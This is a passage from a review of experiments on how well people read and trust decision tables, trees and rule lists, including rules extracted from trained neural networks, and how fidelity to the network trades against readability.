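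| Does smoking matter for a patient over 60 with a negative test? | Compare the two leaves under "Smokes?" | Compare columns 3 and 4, which differ only in the smoking row | See that one rule needs smoking and the other doesn't apply |

From this, you would expect people to do best on the first question with the tree, best on the second with the rule set, and quite well on the third with either the tree or the table.

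The evidence for cognitive fit, the idea that people do better when the format suits the type of task, is mixed. Piltaver and colleagues report that Huysmans's experiment gave it only limited support. Vessey and Weber's result also fits poorly with the predictions above. Identifying the conditions that lead to an action is similar to the second question, which seems suited to rules, but people did better with trees than with structured English, the format in the experiment most like a rule set.

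Two 1992 studies by Santos-Gomez, covered in Verhelle and Vanthienen's overview, further support the idea. The participants were not programmers and had no experience of expert systems, which are programs that make decisions using rules written by specialists. In one study, they wrote rules faster and more accurately with a table editor than with an ordinary text editor. In the other, they answered several types of question about rules shown either as a table or as text. The table helped only with questions where its layout made it quicker to search for symbols and match them.

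Gorla, Pu and Rom (1995) also found that the best format varied. They compared structured English, decision tables and Nassi-Shneiderman charts, which show a program's logic as nested boxes. Their two experiments measured how well people understood the information in each format, both by itself and together with the rest of a specification, and how long this took. Structured English was best for smaller problems and technically minded readers, while tables were best for moderately large problems and readers from management. Because this result pairs small problems with technical readers and larger ones with managers, we can't easily tell whether problem size or type of reader made the difference. A loan officer with an extracted model is closer to the managers, which modestly favours tables.

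A weakness of cognitive fit as an explanation is that, after any experiment, researchers can easily decide that the best format was the one that fitted. For a fair test, they would need to write down beforehand which format suits which question, as in the table above, and then check how often they were right. Until someone does this for the investment game and the credit questions, cognitive fit is only one possible reason why their results differ.

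If the best format depends on the question, people don't need to choose just one. Tanaka, Aoyama and colleagues (1993) built a program called DECISIONBOX that let an expert switch between a table, rules and a tree at any time. An extraction program could easily do the same, since converting between formats doesn't change the model's predictions. However, people might stick with the format they like, even if they read another one better.

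### Columns and compactness

Tables might also help because they list the inputs in a fixed order. Every column of the running example's table has the blood test at the top, then age, then smoking. A tree can test different inputs in different branches. This reduces the number of checks, but a reader who wants to find everything the model does with one input has to search the whole tree. Rules written as text help the reader even less, since each rule can mention its inputs in any order.

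The experiment by Yuan and colleagues separates the effect of listing inputs in a consistent order from the effect of aligning them in columns, although they didn't design it to. They sorted the rules by outcome and the inputs by how often the rules used them, and kept this order throughout the study. The group that read ordinary text therefore also saw the inputs in a consistent order, but not in columns. Readers who had columns took about half as long to answer questions about what the rules predict. A consistent order is evidently not enough, and much of the benefit comes from being able to look straight down a column.

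Ming and colleagues note that all the earlier studies they knew of had presented rules as plain text. The column layout may therefore account for much of the tables' lead over rules in the 2011 experiment. An experimenter could test this by giving one group rules as plain text, a second the same rules in columns and a third a single-hit table.

Columns can't be the whole reason people do better with tables than with trees, because a drawn tree, unlike plain text, has its own visual structure. Piltaver and colleagues give a list of trees' strengths, taken from Freitas's paper, that starts with the graphical layout and the hierarchy. It also includes a tree's ability to leave out inputs it doesn't need. The weaknesses are that a tree's structure can force it to include irrelevant conditions and to repeat whole sections, as when tree B checks the blood test in two places.

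A contracted table shares these weaknesses to some extent, because each of its columns has the same conditions as a path in the matching tree. Compactness therefore can't explain why someone would read a table better or worse than a tree with the same content in the same order. It could explain a difference between a table and a rule set, but the rule set is often shorter, so compactness would make it easier to read than the table, which is the opposite of the 2011 result.

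Ordinary text is compact in the sense that it takes up little space, but that kind of compactness doesn't seem to help readers. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, readers were faster with layouts that took up more space.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes MARS, a method that aims to make models compact by giving people less to read. It favours small models, and one of its conditions can accept several values, such as "the applicant is a student, retired or unemployed", where other methods might need three rules. The researchers sent a short survey to 70 undergraduates, who had to answer a screening question about rules before continuing. The researchers measured how long students took to understand a model and use it to make two predictions. Students took less than half as long with MARS as with CBA or Ripper, two older rule-learning methods, and accuracy was as high as with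 any method in the survey.

The survey doesn't show how much of this was due to the multi-value conditions, because each method learned its own model from the data, so the models differed in size and content as well as in how they were written. The students were also answering questions about a method that the people running the survey had invented. But the result agrees with the alien experiments, in which people took longer as the rule sets grew.

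### What practice changes

A format that beginners find easy may not be the one they use best after a few weeks. Gettys (1986) recommended tables to people who write technical documents because tables need no special symbols or shapes, so both programmers and non-programmers can understand them. Gettys still thought it worth taking time to explain how to use one.

Practice can also shrink the differences between formats. In the early 1980s, research seemed to show that programmers did better with conditions written with each "if" nested inside another than with an older style that jumps between labelled lines. Vessey and Weber (1984) argued that these studies had mixed up several programming tasks. They concluded that if researchers separated the tasks and trained programmers to do each one, it was no longer clear which style was better.

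Halverson (1993), in *An Empirical Investigation Comparing IF-THEN Rules and Decision Tables*, followed 30 undergraduates for eight weeks while they learned to write the logic of expert systems in both formats. The significant differences were these:

| When | Measure | Better format | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | Covering cases consistently | Tables | below 0.01 |
| After eight weeks | Completeness | Rules | below 0.05 |
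| After eight weeks | Correctness | Rules | below 0.01 |
| After eight weeks | Students' preference | Tables | below 0.05 |
| After eight weeks | Perceived ease | Tables | below 0.01 |

After four weeks, the results favoured tables. By the eighth week, the students wrote better rules than tables, but they still preferred tables and thought them easier.

Writing a model is a different skill from reading one, so we can't conclude that people would also come to read rules better than tables. One of the main advantages of writing tables by hand is that empty or contradictory columns are easy to spot. Schiffman and Greenes (1994), for example, turned a guideline on hepatitis B immunisation into a table and found that some combinations of circumstances had no recommendation. A single-hit table from an extraction program has no such gaps, so this advantage matters to people who write or edit rules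 but hardly at all to people who only read them.

Halverson's results still suggest caution about the 2011 experiment, whose participants were novices. A hospital that adopts an extracted model may expect its staff to use it for years, but none of these studies compared how well people read tables, trees and rules after that much practice.

### Rule sets and rule lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared rule sets with rule lists in a 2016 experiment that influenced the design of the alien studies. According to Yuan and colleagues, Lakkaraju's team argued that rule lists are easier to interpret than general trees because they are less complex, and that rule sets are easier still because people can describe more precisely where the model's prediction changes.

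The running example shows why. To say who is predicted to have the disease, a reader can copy out the two rules in the rule set, but a reader of the rule list has to combine line 3 with the two lines above it. In a list of 20 lines, the last could depend on the other 19.

Rule sets probably have their greatest advantage when the task is to describe a model. To classify one patient, the reader of a list can stop at the first line that matches, while the reader of a rule set may have to check that no other rule conflicts with the one that matches. Lakkaraju and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they were introducing their own method for learning rule sets.

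The student survey in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* did ask for predictions, and rule lists did badly there too. Students were least accurate with the one method, out of five, that produced a rule list. The paper suggests that chains of "else if" are a little harder to understand than separate rules. Students were still quicker with the list than with the rules from CBA and Ripper. People who jump to a line that seems to match and forget the lines above it would be quick but often wrong, although a difference in the models themselves could also produce this pattern.

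Andrew Silva and colleagues compared a tree and a rule list with a small neural network in a study of 15 people, who found the tree and the list easier to use than the network. In the much larger experiment by Slack and colleagues, people also did far better with trees than with networks. Fifteen people can be enough to reveal a large gap, but they are too few to settle whether a tree is easier to use than a list.

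Most of these comparisons tested logic unrelated to neural networks, or models learned directly from data. Osbert Bastani and colleagues came closer to this report's subject when they compared rules with a tree extracted from a trained model.

### Confidence, ease and written explanations

In the 2011 experiment, confidence and accuracy pointed the same way, since both were highest for tables. They don't always move together. Yuan and colleagues had expected readers of ordinary text to be more confident than the others, because they were using a familiar layout. The differences were small and mostly in the other direction:

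| Layout, compared with ordinary text | Accuracy, first kind of question | Confidence | Accuracy, second kind of question | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned text | +3 points | +0.25 | 0 points | +0.12 |
| Aligned symbols | +2 points | +0.21 | −2 points | +0.05 |
| Aligned text and symbols | +2 points | +0.18 | +1 point | −0.08 |

(Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.)

Confidence rose by at most a quarter of a point, even where readers needed only about half as much time. Confidence ratings alone would therefore have shown little benefit from aligning the rules. Familiarity may still have had some effect, since readers were most confident with the aligned layout that used ordinary words. This was true for both kinds of question, although they were slower with that layout than with symbols.

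Pradyumna Tambwekar and colleagues found a clearer difference between people's preferences and their understanding. They showed 231 participants explanations of a self-driving car's decisions as trees, programs or text. Participants rated the text as more usable but understood the car's decisions better with a tree. Choosing the format users liked would therefore have been a mistake if the goal was for them to know what the car would do.

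Written explanations may feel easy partly because they can leave things out. In 1993, Schiffman, Leape and colleagues used decision tables to turn a panel's criteria for heart bypass surgery into guidelines. They reduced 162 rules to 51, and then to eight written statements saying when the operation was appropriate and listing the exceptions. Verhelle and Vanthienen warn that some information was lost, so doctors should use the guidelines with care. An experimenter comparing text with a tree should first check that both give the same prediction for every case, because otherwise readers may prefer the text simply for being a simpler model.

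## Experiments with trees and rules taken from trained models

Many of the experiments so far used rules that researchers wrote by hand or models learned directly from data. An extracted model also has to match the network it came from, and a closer match usually takes more rules or leaves. Someone explaining a network may therefore have to choose between a readable copy and an accurate one.

### How many rules high fidelity takes

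*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that give the same output as a network for every possible input. It works from the network's weights, whereas Trepan uses only the network's outputs. Lal and Mithal illustrate it with a tiny network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The network has two hidden units, each of which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The network predicts "ripe" if the two outputs add up to at least 1.

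Both units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, so the total is 2 and the prediction is "ripe". For every other tomato, both units output 0. NN2Rules gets these outputs by going through the network layer by layer and listing which input values make each unit active and what the unit then outputs. This produces two rules for "ripe", one for medium red tomatoes and one for big red tomatoes, and all other tomatoes are classified as unripe.

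Lal and Mithal did the same for four public data sets, with networks of only nine hidden units. They also made a shorter list for each network, keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case:

| Data set | Rules for 100% fidelity | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
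| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

(The counts cover only the rules for one of the two outputs, since every case that matches none of them gets the other.)

The income network uses nine facts about a person to predict whether they earn over $50,000 a year. Raising the fidelity of its extracted rule set by the last 0.8 percentage points, to 100%, required more than 12,000 additional rules. Most of those rules describe combinations of facts that never occurred in the training data. That data contained only 1,793 different profiles of high earners, so the rule set with perfect fidelity is about seven times as long as a list of those profiles.

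These counts are probably higher than they need to be. NN2Rules always fixes the inputs in the same order, and Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this splits some rules into several narrower ones. Even the two tomato rules could be one, "red and not small". NN2Rules needs 12,802 rules to copy the income network perfectly, but a better method might need far fewer.

Copies with lower fidelity can be much smaller. *RuleMatrix* describes a list of 22 rules that matched a diabetes network in 91% of cases, and Craven and Shavlik's trees for heart disease reached 94.1% fidelity with about 12 internal nodes. The size of a copy also depends a lot on how complicated the network's behaviour is. One of the game-playing networks that Qian and colleagues trained made the same move every time, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly.

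High fidelity can also be less impressive than it sounds when the network gives most cases the same output. If a network rejects 80 of every 100 applicants, a list with no rules that rejects everyone by default has a fidelity of 80%. A list of 20 rules with 91% fidelity improves on that by only 11 percentage points.

### Whether large trees defeat readers

Researchers often assume that people can't understand a large, faithful copy of a model. *RuleMatrix*, for example, describes a tree with over 100 nodes as hardly easy to understand. This seems right, but the researchers did not test it. The paper recommends generating more cases for the network to label until fidelity is good or the rule list becomes too long, and suggests 60 rules as a possible limit.

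Most models that people have read in experiments are much smaller. The animal survey's trees had at most 11 leaves, the alien rule sets had at most ten lines, and Yuan and colleagues used 18 rules. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) used larger trees in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, with up to 30 internal nodes, or 31 leaves if every node has two branches. Some of the trees that Slack and colleagues used had no depth limit and may have been larger still, but the researchers measured the length of a case's path, not the size of the tree.

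We therefore have fairly direct evidence that people get slower and less accurate as trees grow to about 30 leaves. The claim that they cannot cope with 100 or 500 leaves is extrapolated from these results, and how reasonable it is depends on the task. A balanced tree with 512 leaves has a depth of 9, so classifying one case takes nine checks, which is tedious but possible if the reader can follow the drawing. Even the 12,802 income rules would be usable if someone sorted them like a dictionary. Each rule gives the inputs in the same order, so looking up one person would take at most nine steps.

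Nobody could look through 12,802 rules to find out how the network treats married women, however well sorted they were. Size is much more likely to stop readers from understanding the whole model than from finding one prediction. The experiment by Confalonieri and colleagues somewhat supports this, because larger trees slowed people down more when they had to inspect a tree than when they had to classify a case.

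### Trepan Reloaded

Confalonieri and colleagues developed Trepan Reloaded, a version of Trepan that uses an ontology to favour conditions about general concepts. They wanted to know whether people understand its trees better than ordinary ones.

Ordinary Trepan generally prefers the condition with the highest information gain, which measures how well the condition separates cases with different outputs. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

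H(S) = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of cases in group S that get output c. Entropy is 0 if all the cases get the same output and 1 if they are split evenly between two outputs. The information gain of a condition is the entropy of the group minus the size-weighted average entropy of the smaller groups it creates.

Suppose a network accepts 50 of 100 loan applicants. It accepts 45 of the 60 with a credit history and 5 of the 40 without one. Splitting on credit history lowers the entropy from 1 to an average of 0.70, a gain of 0.30. If the network accepts 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, splitting on gender has a gain of only 0.03, so ordinary Trepan would choose credit history.

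Trepan Reloaded multiplies each feature's information gain by 1 minus the information content of the matching concept in an ontology. In the small loan ontology, gender has an information content of 0.46, so its gain falls from 0.03 to 0.016. Credit history isn't in the ontology, so its gain becomes zero and the algorithm splits on gender.

The loan ontology used in the experiment had no concept for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either. Gender became the top condition in the small loan tree that the researchers published.

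The researchers trained one network on loan records and one on heart disease records. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with ordinary Trepan, and three more with Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had doctorates and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Each participant saw the six trees from one network, without knowing which ones used an ontology.

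In the classification task, participants worked out the tree's prediction for a given case. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example that education can affect the decision for a female applicant. In the third task in the table below, which the researchers called empowerment, participants worked out what a rejected applicant could do to get a different decision.

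| Task | Correct, ordinary Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, ordinary Trepan | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants did better with the ontology trees on every measure, felt more confident, and rated those trees as easier to understand. For classification and inspection, more complex trees (by the measure that combines leaves and branches) lowered accuracy and slowed people down. The ontology still helped after the researchers controlled for complexity, and helped about as much with complex trees as with simple ones.

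The classification times for ordinary Trepan had a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 65, so a few very slow answers must have pulled the average up. The main analysis used the logarithms of the times, which reduces this problem, and the difference was still highly significant.

A bigger problem is that the study used only 12 trees. The participants gave 756 answers in the first two tasks, which is enough to show that people did better with these six ontology trees than with these six ordinary ones. The answers are much weaker evidence about ontology trees in general, because anything unusual about one tree affected everybody who saw it. The complexity measure also describes the whole tree and doesn't include how far down the tree people had to go to answer each question. If the cases in the classification task happened to have shorter paths in the ontology trees, people would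 have answered faster for that reason alone.

The experiment also can't show that general concepts made the trees easier to understand, because Trepan Reloaded both favours general concepts and drops every input missing from the ontology. Either change could make a tree easier to read. Confalonieri and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding a third set of trees, extracted with ordinary Trepan from only the inputs that appear in the ontology.

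Dropping inputs can also make a question easier just by removing the input the question is about. Education can't appear in a loan tree from Trepan Reloaded, so a reader judging the statement about education can see that the word is missing and correctly answer that education has no effect. With an ordinary tree that tests education, the reader has to find the condition and check whether a female applicant can reach it. The first answer is quicker and more likely to be right, but it applies only to the tree. The network received education as an input and may well use it.

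### A larger tree against a shorter rule list

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also compared two copies of the same model in different formats. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and is about as hard to read as a neural network. It predicted patients' risk of diabetes from 384 facts about each patient. One copy was a tree with 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and the other was a nine-line rule list.

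The 46 participants were graduate students with a background in machine learning. They answered five questions about each copy and could skip any question that they couldn't answer within a minute or two. The questions covered the following:

- whether the model puts older patients who are otherwise healthy at high risk
- whether being over a certain age raises the risk
- what else the model needs to know about a certain patient
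- for which patients a new diagnosis could raise the predicted risk to high
- which patients a programme to help people stop smoking should target

On average, participants did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. The clearest difference was on the question about missing information. In the rule list version, the patient is between 41 and 52 and takes medication for arthritis. Line 1 covers only patients under 41, so it doesn't apply. Line 2 predicts high risk for anyone who takes a certain strong painkiller, and line 3 predicts low risk for anyone else on arthritis medication. The prediction therefore depends only on whether the patient takes the painkiller, and the other six lines don't matter.

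Only 65% of participants got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people had trouble with the conditional structure of the list, which fits what Lakkaraju and colleagues found with rule lists. Choosing between the models by counting their parts would again have led to the wrong choice. But the researchers had to adapt the patients and the possible answers to each model, so some of the gap could come from one question being harder than the other.

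The participants also worked on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers compared a tree of 15 nodes with what they called a decision set. It was really a rule list, because under the instructions the topmost rule that applied decided. People did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant.

These results suggest that machine learning students can easily understand a tree with 16 leaves. We can't conclude from them how well the same students would understand a larger tree, or how well a doctor would understand this one.

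### Rules in a grid and a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man

*RuleMatrix* tried to make longer rule lists readable by changing the display. Each rule is a row and each input is a column, as in the aligned layouts that Yuan and colleagues tested later. A small chart in each cell shows which values the condition covers. Beside each rule, the display shows its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network on the cases it covers, and marks the cases that the network gets wrong. Users can collapse rules that rarely apply.

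Nine people tested the display with 20 rules extracted from a network that predicts diabetes. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, they answered questions about the rules and the network, and got 120 of 126 right. The mistakes on one question all came from misreading the text of the answers, for example confusing "under 29" with "over 29".

This result is encouraging for a list twice as long as the longest alien rule sets. However, no group used a plain text list, so the test can't show that the grid helped. Six of the nine participants were computer science graduate students, and with so few people, chance could have strongly affected even a score this high.

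Qian and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026, with a harder kind of model. They showed 50 people a tree extracted from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its move in four situations. In an example from the same paper, the features are unnamed numbers from the network's image-processing layers. Feature 13 is 6.81, over the limit of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, under 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, under 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at move 7.

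The task therefore tests whether people can compare numbers and follow branches, which the animal survey had already shown to be easy on small trees. It can't show whether they understood why Ms. Pac-Man should make the move. Qian and colleagues list the loss of meaning as a limitation of their method and hope to find features that people can recognise.

It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the published tree starts with feature 13, and the thresholds along its example path are no higher than about 20. The published tree is also cut off at a depth of three to make it legible, while the fidelity scores are for the full tree. If participants saw the shortened tree, the fidelity scores don't apply to what they read. The paper presents the participants' answers as charts and doesn't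 compare the tree with any other format, so its claim that the method preserves human comprehension has little support.

### Understanding the copy and understanding the original

Confalonieri and colleagues, like Qian and colleagues, counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the extracted tree. This is the right way to test whether people can read the tree. But people extract a tree to learn about the network, and a reader who agrees with the tree is wrong about the network wherever the tree and the network differ.

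A simple calculation shows how the two sources of error combine. Let a be the share of cases in which a reader correctly works out the extracted model's output, and let f be the model's fidelity. If there are only two possible outputs, and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then:

share correct about the network = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

The second part covers cases in which the reader misreads the tree and the tree is also wrong, so the two mistakes cancel out.

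In Confalonieri and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary trees had an average fidelity of about 91% and readers classified 87% of cases correctly, which gives a score of 80%. The ontology trees had an average fidelity of about 90%, but readers classified 94% of cases correctly, which gives a score of 86%. The scores are estimates, because nobody asked the participants to predict what the networks would do, but they suggest that losing a little fidelity can be worthwhile if it makes the tree much easier to read.

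The same reasoning applies to choosing between a small tree and a large one. Suppose a small tree has 88% fidelity and people read it correctly 97% of the time, while a large one has 95% fidelity and people read it correctly 85% of the time. The scores are 86% and 82%, so people would know more about the network from the small tree. The large tree would be better if people could read it correctly about 90% of the time. An experimenter could find the best size by measuring fidelity and reading accuracy at each size. Confalonieri and colleagues used trees of three sizes but reported only their average fidelity.

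In practice, an extracted model's mistakes are not spread evenly. Lal and Mithal measured fidelity separately for the test cases that each network got wrong, using a simplified Trepan that learned only from the training cases:

| Data set | Trepan's fidelity on all test cases | Trepan's fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% |
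| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% |

Fidelity was lower on the network's mistakes in all four data sets. The figure for cars is very low but seems to come from only 13 mistakes, of which the tree reproduced five. Since there were two possible outputs, the tree gave the correct answer for the other eight, so it couldn't show anyone why the network had misjudged those cars. Full-size Trepan, which generates extra cases, might do better, but an overall fidelity of 95% doesn't guarantee high fidelity on the cases that people most want to investigate.

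Bastani and colleagues came closer than the others to testing what readers learned about the original model. For four of their five diabetes questions, they worked out the correct answers for the random forest itself. The tree gave the same answers as the forest on all four questions, but the rule list did so on only three. A student who understood the rule list perfectly would therefore have been wrong about the forest on one question.

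This check tested the answers, though, not the students. It also dealt with averages. For a question about older patients, for example, the researchers used the forest's most common prediction for such patients, so the tree could pass even if it was wrong about many individuals. The check also left out the question about missing information, on which the tree had its clearest advantage with readers.

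*RuleMatrix* asked participants what the original network would most likely predict for a given case, and all 18 answers were correct. But the paper doesn't explain whether the answers were scored against the network's predictions or those of the rules. The display could also show the network's prediction for any case a user entered, so some participants may have looked it up. None of these four experiments clearly scored readers' predictions against the original model.

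A reader who predicts a model's outputs well may still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest and compared them node by node. When they used 2,000 new cases to choose each split, an average of 52% of the corresponding nodes had the same condition. With 20,000 cases, the figure was 67%. The figures for an older method were 22% and 25%. The students read a tree picked at random from those built with 1,000 cases per split, so another pick might have given them a different account of the same forest.

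The same problem is more worrying in the loan trees. Trees from ordinary Trepan and Trepan Reloaded had almost identical average fidelity, 92.8% and 92.6%, but only ordinary Trepan could use credit history. Someone who read the small ontology tree might conclude that the bank's network decides mainly by gender. That could be true, but the tree is poor evidence for it, because Trepan Reloaded was built to prefer gender to more specialised inputs and could not use credit history.

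An extracted model that usually matches a network's individual decisions can still get very different results over a series of them. Qian and colleagues extracted two models from a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations, and a logistic regression did so in 73%. When each model flew the spacecraft, the tree earned 46% of the network's score and the regression earned 198%. One different action changes the situations that follow, so a reader who usually predicts the next action correctly could still be badly wrong about how the flight ends.

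A direct test of what people learn about the original model would not be difficult to run. Participants would study the extracted model, predict the network's outputs for new cases, and be scored against its actual outputs. Some cases should be ones where the extracted model and the network give different outputs. A control group should make predictions without seeing the extracted model, since people may do quite well by guessing the more common output. The experimenter could also give half of the participants figures for how reliable each rule or leaf is. In the *RuleMatrix* test, participants correctly picked out the rule that best represented the network in 17 of 18 answers, so people can read such figures. We don't yet know from these experiments whether the figures would make people doubt a rule when they should.

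## What people say they understand or find believable

The experiments so far hardly measured how believable people find a rule, which partly determines whether they doubt it. Researchers have to measure this by asking people. They have also used people's opinions to measure comprehensibility, which is harder to justify because they could test whether people understand the rule instead.

### Choosing between pairs of models

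In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students which model in a pair was more understandable. This is the compare task in Piltaver and colleagues' list. The models came from six learning programs, three that grow trees and three that learn rules. The programs had learned from two small public data sets. Labor is about whether the terms of an employment contract are acceptable, and Contact Lenses is about which type of lens suits a patient.

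To turn the choices into a ranking, Allahyari and Lavesson used the analytic hierarchy process, which De Felice and Petrillo, in *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe as one of the most widely known methods for decisions with several criteria. In its usual form, each comparison gets a number for how strongly one option beats the other. Suppose a student finds a tree twice as understandable as a rule set and four times as understandable as a rule list, and finds the rule set four times as understandable as the list:

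| | Against tree | Against rule set | Against rule list | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Rule set | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Rule list | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

A common way to calculate the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide it by the sum of the cube roots for all rows. The student's answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that the rule set is only twice as understandable as the list. The method averages out small inconsistencies like this one, and a separate check detects large ones. The weights are only relative, so a tree with a weight of 0.55 could still confuse everyone who tried to use it.

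Trees generally ranked above rules. But each program had learned its own model, as in the student survey on MARS, so the ranking may not have been due to the format.

Students in the study found smaller models more understandable for the Contact Lenses dataset, but larger ones more understandable for Labor. *On the Understandability of Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2017) lists the study as evidence against the assumption that shorter rules are easier to understand, but the sentence it quotes from the study links larger models to lower understandability "at least in some cases".

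Allahyari and Lavesson attributed this to the students knowing something about jobs but little about prescribing lenses. Extra steps and inputs may help readers who can relate them to what they already know, and burden those who can't. This is plausible, but the two data sets differ in many ways besides familiarity. A better test would show the same models to people who know the subject and people who don't.

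### Longer rules can be more believable

Fürnkranz and colleagues paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada seven cents per judgment to say which of two rules was more plausible. The workers answered on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The researchers collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people over five experiments.

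The experiment on length used 158 pairs, each with a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. Two rules from the mushroom data show how such a pair can arise. The short rule, "If it smells foul, it is poisonous", picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The long rule has five conditions (white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) and picks out 2,192. Neither rule picks out any edible mushrooms. A learning program could barely separate the two by accuracy, so any strong preference between them must come from the reader.

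The researchers chose topics that people could understand without being able to tell whether a rule was true. A positive correlation below means that people favoured the longer rule more strongly as the difference in length grew.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | People | Correlation with length | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 93 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 41 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
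| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | 40 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 84 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no clear difference for the other two subjects. The p-values are probably too low, because Fürnkranz and colleagues treated every judgment as independent, although many came from the same person or concerned the same pair of rules. The strongest result also rests on only ten pairs. We can still say with some confidence that people showed no general preference for short rules. This doesn't conflict with the alien experiments, in which longer rule sets took more time to use, because a rule can take longer to apply and still be easier to believe.

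Longer rules also have different conditions, and those may have persuaded people rather than the length. Other workers judged how relevant each condition seemed, for example whether an Academy Award would contribute to a good film rating. For cities, a rule's plausibility had a correlation of 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition, higher than with its length. For mushrooms, where the workers judged inputs such as cap shape, the correlation was 0.27 for the relevance of the most relevant input but −0.11 for the average relevance. One convincing condition can apparently make a whole rule plausible, and a longer rule has more chances to include one.

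An earlier study by Heiko Paulheim, one of the three researchers, also suggests that content matters more than length. People gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if at least one record was made there and it has at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules separated the cities well, and anyone could apply either.

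### How readers misjudge rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked to psychology for reasons people might favour longer rules. The best-known candidate is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of Linda, a woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

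The comparison with rules is loose. Adding a detail to a claim about Linda makes the claim less likely to be true, but adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule makes the rule cover fewer cases. If every animal with feathers is a bird, then so is every small animal with feathers. The longer rule holds whenever the shorter one does, so someone who prefers it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

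A more direct explanation for why people prefer longer rules is that they misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, including friends who were not colleagues. In the running example, the rule "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, predict disease" covers 20 of the 100 patients. A reader who understands "and" this way would think it covers all 40 patients over 60, plus any younger smokers. For this reader, each extra condition makes a rule broader, so a long rule seems to explain more than a short one.

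To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with extra screening questions. In each of these questions, one of the two rules contained conditions that could not both be true, and workers had to prefer the other rule.

| | Failed the screening quiz | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, original quiz | 11% | 0.20 |
| Cities, with questions on "and" | 31% | −0.03 |
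| Mushrooms, original quiz | 13% | 0.37 |
| Mushrooms, with questions on "and" | 44% | 0.28 |

The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms, so misreading probably accounts for some of it. But the harder quiz may also have removed careless or hurried workers, who could differ from the rest in other ways. Between a fifth and a third more workers failed once the quiz tested the meaning of "and", which suggests that many of the original judgments came from people who didn't understand the rules. The plausibility scale could not detect this, because someone who misreads a rule can still rate how plausible it is.

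Another experiment tested whether people pay enough attention to the amount of evidence behind a rule. One pair predicted that films would get bad ratings:

| Rule | Films that match | Correctly predicted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language films | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language films released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% |

The longer rule looks slightly better, but 55 films are too few to show a difference of one percentage point. If we treat the films as random samples, the approximate 95% range is 49% to 55% for the shorter rule and 40% to 66% for the longer one, so we know much less about the longer rule than the shorter one.

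Workers who saw the share correct and the number of films for 32 pairs of film rules tended to prefer rules with a higher share correct (a correlation of 0.24), but their preferences were not significantly correlated with the number of films (−0.08). Workers who didn't see these figures showed no such preference, so seeing them must have made the difference. Psychologists call this neglect of the amount of evidence "insensitivity to sample size".

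The same problem is likely to arise in displays that show the fidelity of each extracted rule, as *RuleMatrix* does. Readers would probably find a rule that matches the network in all five cases it covers more trustworthy than one that matches it in 480 out of 500. Giving a range instead of a single percentage might help, although the experiment didn't test this.

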